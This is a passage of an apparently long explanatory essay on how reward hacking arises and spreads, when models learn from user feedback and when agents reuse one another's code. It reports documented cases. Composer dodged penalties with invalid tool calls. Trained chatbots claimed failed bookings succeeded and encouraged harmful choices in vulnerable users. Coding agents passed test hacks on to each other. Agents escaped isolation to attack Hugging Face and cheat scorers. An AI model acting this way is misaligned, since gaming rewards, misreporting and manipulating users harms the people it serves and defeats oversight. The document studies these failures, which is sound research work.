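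Trivedi and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and both outcomes are possible. Restaurants lose money from phantom bookings and can change their policies, but a reader whose interests narrow gradually may not notice anything to resist. In another of their examples, which is closer to the unit tests, junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations and senior ones lose practice. The system then learns from doctors who increasingly agree with it. Its measured accuracy could rise while doctors become less able to catch its errors.

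Nobody appears to have published results from running the unit tests on a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes a way to do it. A consequence-blind system chooses its outputs without regard to how they will affect the world. The test would put a pretrained model in the repeated dilemma, either by describing the goal in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model with rewards that count only the current step. If a fine-tuned model still cooperated with its future self, the author would consider this fairly strong evidence that the system is dangerous.

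Such a result would be hard to interpret. The tests were meant to compare learning algorithms, but a pretrained language model may cooperate because it is imitating the people in its training text, which is full of people who plan ahead. A commenter on the proposal sees this as a central obstacle, and one suggestion in the discussion is to use material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language. The paper describing the tests is probably in the training data too, so a capable model might recognise the dilemma and behave as the testers hope.

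There is a reason to expect that language models, after their initial training, will not act to change the data they are scored on. They learn by predicting text that people have already written, which their predictions cannot change. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that this protection partly fails when models train on text that other models have written or influenced, and that the effect on training is unclear. It also cautions that training a model only on its next prediction does not guarantee that its internal computation will be equally short-sighted.

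## Learning from users after release

When a company retrains a released language model on its users' reactions, the model influences its own training data, because its replies affect how users react. The fastest form of this feedback loop is real-time reinforcement learning, in which the company repeatedly retrains the model on signals from its current users.

### The loop and its weak points

Each round starts when the company releases a checkpoint. As people use it, software records what they do, such as clicking thumbs-up, deleting code the model wrote or complaining in their next message. The company converts these records into rewards, often after discarding some, and a training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. If the resulting checkpoint passes the company's tests, the company releases it and the next round begins.

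An exploit can enter at any of these steps:

| Step | How an exploit can enter |
|---|---|
| People use the model | A reply changes what they believe or do before they judge it |
| Software records their reactions | Users approve of work whose faults they cannot see, or hostile users send false signals |
| The company computes a reward | Some bad results leave no record, or the software discards it |
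| Training updates the model | The model learns which users reward harmful replies, and gives such replies only to them |
| The company decides on a release | Its tests miss the exploit, or count the same reactions that the model has learned to attract |

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback could spread false information through a model's answers, even if the attackers, whom it calls unprivileged users, could only rate the model's outputs. Learning from users also has other weak points that don't require an attacker.

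### Cursor's coding model

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the whole process of learning from users at Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns mainly in simulated environments, which can reproduce a programmer's computer much more accurately than the programmer's behaviour. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate the user.

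In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the result for regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day. The short cycle also keeps the training data nearly "on-policy", meaning generated by the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

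In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company's post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates for these figures. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some of the improvement may have come from shorter waits.

Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor calculated rewards. The model works by calling tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

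A behaviour can spread this way without ever earning a reward. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Broken calls carry no penalty, so they gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. On a task with an 80% success rate, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, so broken calls have no such advantage. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If they also earned −1 in this example, an honest attempt would be better even on the harder task.

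In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This exploit was harder to separate from good behaviour, because a good assistant should sometimes ask questions. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though the post does not explain how.

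Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it by definition improves the model.

That condition is hard to meet, because a system can exploit the reward computed from users' behaviour without fooling the users. Composer's users could see that it had failed to make an edit or had asked a needless question. One exploit worked because Cursor's software discarded the failures, and the other because it did not penalise the questions.

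Users also notice some faults more easily than others. A programmer soon finds out that a program won't start, but may keep an edit with a security flaw for months, and Cursor's measure would count that edit as a success. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result. Later feedback could also reveal faults that take time to appear.

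All of this evidence comes from Cursor, which sells the product. Cursor can report only the exploits it found, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed. Its admission that it found some is more credible than its claim that users make exploits hard to hide, because the admission does not make the product look good.

### Hearts and farewells

In ordinary conversation, users often have no way to check a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers used a million conversations to train a reward model to predict the reactions.

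Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score for predicted Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users, but the researchers had not directly optimised any of those versions for Love. They then trained three otherwise identical versions with different weights on the predicted reactions, kept the weights on helpfulness and safety constant, and randomly assigned users to the three versions.

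| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages (128 instead of 100). The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

People often send a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes did so turn after turn when the user had given no clear instruction. Both versions trained for Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is another example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because adding a friendly farewell does not make a conversation satisfying,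 even though the two often occur together.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained for Love.

Because users met the versions at random, the extra weight on Love is a convincing explanation for the differences between them. The experiment provides much less evidence about harm, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and a needless goodbye is mostly an annoyance.

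### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

The danger is greater when users approve of something that hurts them. Feedback is gameable if a model can make it positive through harmful or deceptive behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from gameable feedback, using other language models in place of the users.

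The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already given safety training. In each round, the model held a new set of conversations, and a simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then repeated the process with the updated model. The roughly 128,000 starting prompts covered four settings.

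| Setting | What made the feedback gameable | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users wanted approval for harmful behaviour | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice | Users who chose a harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings | To omit the risks and encourage the action |
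| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost always behaved well outside the advice setting. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist with a gambling addiction for planning to take medicine from work and sell it.

Not everybody in the therapy setting would realistically want harmful approval, so Williams and colleagues made only some users gameable, giving them traits such as gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot. When 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harm with them while behaving properly with the rest.

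Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. If the model gives that reply to everybody, the average rating falls by 2.88 points. If it gives the reply only to the gameable users, the average rises by 0.06 points, and a company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement. The reward therefore favours targeting a minority, however small, provided that the model can recognise it.

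In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model learned to target gameable users even without an obvious sign of vulnerability. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, it used that to tell them apart. When they began with identical messages, it used their later replies, but made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

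General tests did not reliably reveal these changes. Even when all users were gameable, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of the users in the therapy setting were gameable, there was no difference in scores. A benchmark cannot detect behaviour that appears only with a certain kind of user if it never includes such users.

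The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. These examples had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the data. But they improved the model's benchmark scores, which could persuade a developer that the problem had gone away.

Filtering the training data worked better in some settings. A stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, discouraging users from booking at all. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

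In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues found that it could learn this from borderline conversations that the filter had allowed. Removing the worst examples may therefore not be enough if the remaining ones still reward slightly more harmful behaviour.

### The limits of simulated feedback

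The experiment made exploits easier to learn than they might be in practice. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting turned out well for the user in the short term. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both are unrealistic. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. In a real product, a model might receive too little feedback from a small group of users to learn how to exploit them, although vulnerable users might give feedback more often than others.

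Simulation could also understate the problem. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce clear increases in harm, so they could not test manipulation that develops slowly.

Testing on real people would be costly and could be unethical in a therapy setting. Williams and colleagues point to a less risky study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions. This finding supports the general mechanism in real people, but it does not show that a chatbot would learn to exploit a vulnerable minority.

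Williams and colleagues also found the same kinds of harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examined the therapy, advice and political settings with gameable simulated users. It concluded that safety training can increase or reduce the harm that emerges, depending on how the environment is designed. This fits the mixed results of 2024 and makes it risky to generalise from any one simulation.

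### What OpenAI's testers noticed

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached far more people than any of these experiments. It had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off".

These testers talk to each new model before its release. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also had no deployment test that measured sycophancy. When it had to choose, it relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

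OpenAI's A/B tests were a weak check on the model because they counted the same kind of user reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, that it was partly trained on. If flattery earns approval in training, it will probably do so in the tests too. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than the size of the group might suggest.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

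OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A forum post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The episode partly supports Cursor's argument about real users. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the launch and reversed the update within days. But earlier user feedback had also helped the update pass testing, and people had to interpret the later signals before anything changed. A system that automatically retrained on user approval might have made the model more sycophantic instead.

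It is less certain that the thumbs data caused the problem, because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data, which would have been a much stronger test. Its account also describes risks to mental health but does not measure how many people the update harmed.

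OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give informal testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before release.

### When engagement differs from stated preference

Social media ranking systems learned from users' behaviour long before chatbots did, and they offer better evidence on whether engagement reflects what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and viewing time.

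The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Comparing the sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of each user's choice of accounts, at least in the short term.

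Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported feeling worse about their opponents after reading them. Yet earlier tests inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking.

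These differences are modest, and the slight overall preference for the algorithm's selection is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want. The study measured immediate reactions, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on people's hostility towards political opponents over periods from two weeks to three months. That experiment could not detect some long-term effects, such as writers producing angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them.

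A system that follows users' stated preferences could please them more but expose them to fewer opposing views. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but largely by removing tweets from political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

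### Companion chatbots

Engagement is particularly closely tied to the product itself in chatbots designed for companionship and role-play. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models for the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions, using judgments from paid annotators as the main reward and users' behaviour to help choose training data.

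Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual range, but in only 43.7% of those on internal conversations. In the live test, regular use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against a reward model that was unreliable for the new replies. They now aim for a rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

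This resembles the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory, with live engagement as the gold score. It is good evidence that the same failure occurs in a commercial product. But engagement is itself a proxy for what users want from a companion. The seven successful versions could therefore also have included changes that users would later regret, most of which could not be detected within a week.

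Which replies an exploit favours also depends on which reaction the company measures. Love reactions favoured replies that ended a conversation. One signal that Nie and colleagues used, whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, favours replies that prolong it. Neither signal distinguishes a lonely person who feels better after a long conversation from one who neglects friends to have it.

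Training for approval also seems to have its largest effect on companionship. Han and colleagues found that, among the most common uses of Meta's chatbot, Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People may have enjoyed these conversations more, or they may have reacted to a warmer tone that gave them no lasting benefit. We can't tell which from the number of Love reactions, and Han and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing.

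Williams and colleagues note that the best-known examples of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot from Chai Research, a company that had published work on training chatbots for engagement. Williams and colleagues thought the published messages looked consistent with the behaviour of their own trained models and could have resulted from that kind of training.

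The death is documented, but its connection to engagement training is an inference. A companion chatbot may attract more people in crisis than an ordinary assistant does, and a poorly trained model can encourage self-harm without having been rewarded for it. A few prominent cases are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Meta's A/B tests have the right basic design for this because they assign people to different versions at random. To detect dependence or a decline in mental health, researchers would need to follow those people for months and ask about their lives as well as count their messages.

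## Exploits that spread between agents without retraining

Training on users' reactions spreads an exploit by changing a model's weights. An exploit can also spread while the weights stay fixed, because people and software keep text, code and notes that score well and give them to models. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, for example, only the prompts changed. Coding agents often work from stored material, such as their own earlier drafts, a team's shared code or another agent's plan.

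### One model and a faulty test

In the simplest case, a single model writes a program, reads the results of automated tests, and tries again. If a test is wrong, the model may change a correct program into an incorrect one that passes. This is a form of in-context reward hacking, in which the exploit comes from text the model has just read rather than from further training.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 184 programming competition problems. Each problem came with four public tests, and the researchers swapped the expected answers of two of them, making both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed. It could revise the program eight times, while hidden tests measured whether the program really worked. A correct program failed only the two wrong tests, so the model received misleading feedback when its program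 was correct.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.9% of the problems at its first attempt, 60.5% after one revision and 51.2% after eight. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision, recovered to 79.7% after the second, then fluctuated, finishing at 78.1%. It tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, then undo the change when the next test contradicted it. When all the tests were correct, Claude's results improved with each revision, so revising was not harmful in itself.

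For most models, the most common failure was a program that had gradually come to solve a different problem. Hardcoding a wrong answer for a particular input was rarer. Much of the decline therefore looks like a model correcting a supposed misreading of the task. This is still an exploit because the change improves the visible score and makes the program worse. Selection plays only a small part here, since there is one draft at a time and the model itself determines how to change it.

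Training on correct tests made models more susceptible. Chen and colleagues counted 229 hacking revisions by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and 855 after training it to write code over several turns. A revision counted only if the new program also passed the correct public tests, so some of the increase may reflect better programming. When they added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the count fell to 85. The model also scored slightly lower on a separate benchmark, 37.4% instead of 38.0%, which they attribute to it becoming more cautious about feedback in general. For a second small model, the same change reduced the count only from 196 to 119.

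### Source agents and confirmed hacks

A faulty test affects one conversation, but an exploit can spread to other agents if they reuse the code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They first needed "source" agents that had learned to hack through training, without being told to.

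The researchers made the source models from two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B. They first trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned three ways of passing coding tests without solving the problem and described them as misaligned behaviour. They then trained it to follow instructions using ordinary conversations, after removing any that mentioned the exploits. Finally, each model went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard competition problems, with a prompt that did not mention hacking. Both learned to hack, but they used different exploits most often. In the hacks that the researchers audited, the Gemma source's written reasoning never revealed the exploit, while the Qwen source's did in 70% of cases.

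The reward came from a "leaky" evaluator, with known weaknesses that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. For auditing, the researchers also used a strict evaluator, which ran each program in isolation and compared its answers with the expected ones. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three known exploits, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. Neither an exploit nor a strict failure is enough evidence alone, because a program that contains an exploit may also solve the problem honestly, and one that fails the strict evaluator may do so for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. The count excludes other exploits, so the true amount of hacking could be higher.

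### Adoption from examples

In the basic experiment, a target model with no such training was shown three, five or ten of a source's passing programs, presented as its team's earlier work on other tasks. It then had one attempt at a new problem, without feedback. After ten examples from the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. After only three examples, the rate for Opus 4.7 was 51.5%.

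The Gemma source had much less influence: Opus 4.7 hacked in 18.6% of submissions after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the Gemma source's exploit looked out of place in a solution, while the Qwen source's looked like routine supporting code. When the source models had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, targets hacked in at most about 2% of submissions.

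The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the much more capable GPT-5.5 both had a rate of only 0.4%. A lack of skill probably explains Qwen's low rate, but not GPT-5.5's. A low rate on the first attempt also does not guarantee a low rate on later ones. When targets could revise their programs after reading the test results, GPT-5.5, again given ten examples from the Qwen source, hacked in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. Repeated feedback seems to make models more likely to use a known exploit once honest work has failed.

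These results come from an artificial library. The prompt told the target models that the examples had passed the automated grader, and nearly all the exploits in circulation came from agents that the researchers had prepared. The rates measure how readily a model copies a hack from code that appears successful, but not how often it would find such code in ordinary work.

### When a small share of hacks grows

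To test whether hacks would persist without the source, the researchers arranged six copies of a target model in a chain. The first worked from the source's programs, and each later copy worked from the passing programs of the one before. Across the full set of problems, hacks usually became rarer along the chain, but they often persisted on hard problems, which the target could solve honestly in at most half its attempts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Gemma source, they became much more common.

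A theorem explains the difference. Let x be the share of confirmed hacks among the passing programs of one agent, and suppose the next agent sees k of those programs, drawn at random, before each attempt. Let θ₁ be the probability that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and let u₀ be the probability that it passes when it has seen none. The theorem assumes that an agent never hacks without a hacked example, and that its behaviour depends only on how many it sees. The next agent's share of hacks is then

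x′ = Rx + O(x²), where R = kθ₁ / u₀

R is the propagation factor. The O(x²) term covers cases where an agent sees several hacks at once and is negligible when x is small. A small share therefore grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

The formula follows from counting attempts. When hacks are rare, the chance that one of the k examples is a hack is about kx, so about kxθ₁ of all attempts become hacks. About u₀ of all attempts pass in other ways. Dividing kxθ₁ by u₀ gives the share of hacks among the programs the next agent will see.

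Suppose an agent sees five examples and hacks 12% of the time when one of them is a hack, so kθ₁ = 0.6. On hard problems, it passes honestly in 30% of attempts, so R = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. A 1% share of hacks becomes about 2% in the next agent's programs and 4% in the one after. On easy problems, it passes honestly in 80% of attempts, so R = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and a 1% share shrinks to about 0.24% after five agents. The agent is equally likely to copy a hack in both cases, and hacks pass regardless of difficulty. But on hard problems, most honest attempts fail and never enter the shared pool, so there are fewer genuine solutions to dilute the hacks.

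In the theorem, as in the replicator equation, a rare variant's share changes by a roughly constant factor. But here the factor depends on both whether a hack passes and how readers react to it. The factor describes only the start of the process. Even if it is below 1, a hack that already has a large share could still spread, because several hacked examples together may be more persuasive than one.

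Hu and colleagues estimated the factor for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example contained comments justifying the exploit. Without such comments it was below 1, and on the full set of problems it was below 1 with or without them. The chains' behaviour was consistent with these estimates.

Another experiment tested dilution directly by mixing genuine solutions into the pool of candidate programs on hard problems. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading once the added solutions made up about 53% of candidates. Hacks multiplied when no solutions were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from one model and three chains per condition.

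### Imitation, selection and better excuses

An agent that copies an exploit from an example is imitating, but selection affects which examples are available. Only programs that pass the tests go into the pool, so failed honest attempts are removed and the hacks stay. The dilution experiment shows that the mix of programs in the pool matters. A chain that passed on programs at random, regardless of test results, would have shown how much the selection rule contributes.

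The exploits also changed as they spread. In the chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source, later agents more often added comments excusing the hack, and a language model judge rated the excuses as increasingly persuasive. Later agents also placed the exploit inside otherwise normal code. The sixth agent's programs spread the hack far more effectively than the original source's did. Ten examples raised the hacking rate of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 15.6% to 87.1%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro itself from 14.7% to 83.2%.

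Selection could produce this pattern if justified hacks were copied more often and gradually replaced the others, and the difference in propagation factors supports that explanation. But Gemini may also write better comments than a small model does, whatever it has copied, and that effect belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributed.

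### Plans and shared memory

Hu and colleagues also had the source agents write plans for other agents to implement, a job they had not been trained to do. The Qwen source proposed a hack in 72% of its plans and the Gemma source in 31%. In a separate experiment, a source and a target solved the same series of twelve tasks. Both recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory, which the target could consult on later tasks.

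| Target model | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plans, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

All figures are for the Qwen source. The first two columns give the share of submissions that were confirmed hacks. The last gives the share of problems on which the target hacked at least once in up to 16 attempts. The columns are therefore not strictly comparable, but the order of the models changes completely. Llama never copied the exploit from code but often followed a plan that called for it, while Opus 4.7 did nearly the reverse. A developer who tested only one channel could easily misjudge a model.

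When the planner had not learned to hack, no target hacked on more than about 1% of problems, so the planner's advice accounts for nearly all the hacking. The hacking therefore spread more through targets obeying the planner than through selection. The shared memory is closer to selection because it labels each program with its result, and the target can choose to reuse programs that passed.

Memory that lasts throughout a deployment could give such selection more time to work. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that notes from a few unusual instances of a model could gradually make a rare disposition common. A disposition to influence future instances would have an advantage because it gives a model a reason to write notes that pass it on. Tests before release might miss this because developers cannot easily reproduce the long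 history of choices about which notes to keep.

Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example when the essay appeared. Experiments by Hu and colleagues make one part of the argument more plausible, since behaviour passed between agents through stored text. But that behaviour was a narrow coding trick over twelve tasks, which is very different from a lasting change in a model's values.

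### Which agent gets the work

An exploit can also gain influence without any other agent copying it. Many systems include an orchestrator, a model that assigns each task to one of several agents. Hu and colleagues gave orchestrators a choice of four coders and showed them each coder's earlier programs, its record with the leaky evaluator, and its size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the hacking coder more often than a clean version of the same model in the same position. The preference remained when the researchers withheld size and cost.

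This is a simple form of selection, in which agents with higher measured scores get more work. The comparison with the clean version shows that the hacking caused the extra work. The bias occurred even though the orchestrators had instructions to get tasks solved correctly and could read the code. If the agents share their programs, the extra work also exposes the other agents to more hacked code.

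Combining several agents' work offered better protection if at least one agent had passed honestly, much as honest passes had protected the chains. In another test, a model received four candidate programs, one of them from a hacking source, and wrote the team's final version. If a clean agent's candidate had also passed the leaky evaluator, the final version was a confirmed hack in less than 1% of cases. If only the hacking source's candidate had passed, the rate reached 42.7% for Opus 4.7 with the Gemma source and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Qwen source.

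### What code review fixed and cost

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of code review with the Qwen source as planner. In the first, each coder checked whether its own program really solved the problem and rewrote it if it didn't. This reduced hacking for every coder tested, but most still produced some hacks.

In the second, a separate model accepted or rejected each program. These verifiers blocked most hacks, and several let through none or almost none when the coder received their objections and tried again. But the strictest verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers also accepted more hacks when told that a program had passed its tests, so the leaky score made them less effective.

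Whether review stops a hack from spreading depends on how often it accepts hacks and how often it rejects genuine solutions. If a verifier accepts a fraction a_H of hacks and a fraction a_N of other passing programs, the propagation factor changes from R to R × a_H / a_N. In the example above with R = 2, a verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 80% of genuine solutions reduces the factor to 0.5, and hacks die out. If it accepts 20% of hacks but only 30% of genuine solutions, the factor is 1.33 and hacks still spread, because the verifier rejects most of the solutions that would have diluted them. The formula assumes that review does not change how coders behave, and review was tested only on hacks that began with a plan.

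### Two real cases

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to adopt an extremist persona in its public replies. Zvi's *No, Grok, No* describes how its behaviour worsened after an upgrade, in what is remembered as the "MechaHitler" episode. After experimenting with the wording of Grok's instructions, xAI blamed lines that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), these lines led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of engagement.

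This is mainly evidence of imitation, since Grok matched the posts it read. Selection might have contributed if the most extreme replies attracted more attention and users then asked for more of the same, but xAI's explanation does not depend on that. To show that selection contributed, we would need evidence that replies with more engagement had more influence on later ones.

The second case involved agents that exchanged information on purpose. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were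 impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Most of the information they came to share was about cheating.

Agents that joined later could build on methods others had found, so exploits spread between agents within days and without retraining. But much of this was deliberately organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Selection on each agent's own score would disfavour that behaviour.

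Agents may still have reused methods that worked more than methods that failed, which would be selection among ideas. The numbers of messages and participants do not show whether this happened. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

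## Competition between models and products

An orchestrator that sends work to the agent with the best test record has to choose between whole agents, with all their traits. Customers do the same when they choose between products, as do people who vote on a public leaderboard or decide which model to release.

A harmful trait may attract customers, as flattery can, or it may belong to a product that wins for another reason. Suppose assistant A completes 80% of its users' tasks and makes up 3% of the figures it quotes, while assistant B completes 75% and makes up 1%. If customers notice only the completed tasks, A gains market share and invented figures become more common, although nobody chose A for them. The Price equation treats this the same way as a market in which invented figures attract customers, because it depends only on the covariance between success and the trait. The difference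 matters to the company, however, because it could stop A from inventing figures without losing customers, whereas a product that sells through flattery would lose some if it stopped flattering.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models compete for an audience's approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches and social media posts about news stories. For each message, they gave the model a real product description, candidate biography or news article and instructed it to stay faithful to that source.

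GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas with short biographies, some of them film characters. For each description, the model being trained wrote two messages and each persona chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message most personas preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each persona thought of the two messages. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new descriptions for each task, using GPT-4o to check the messages for particular harms.

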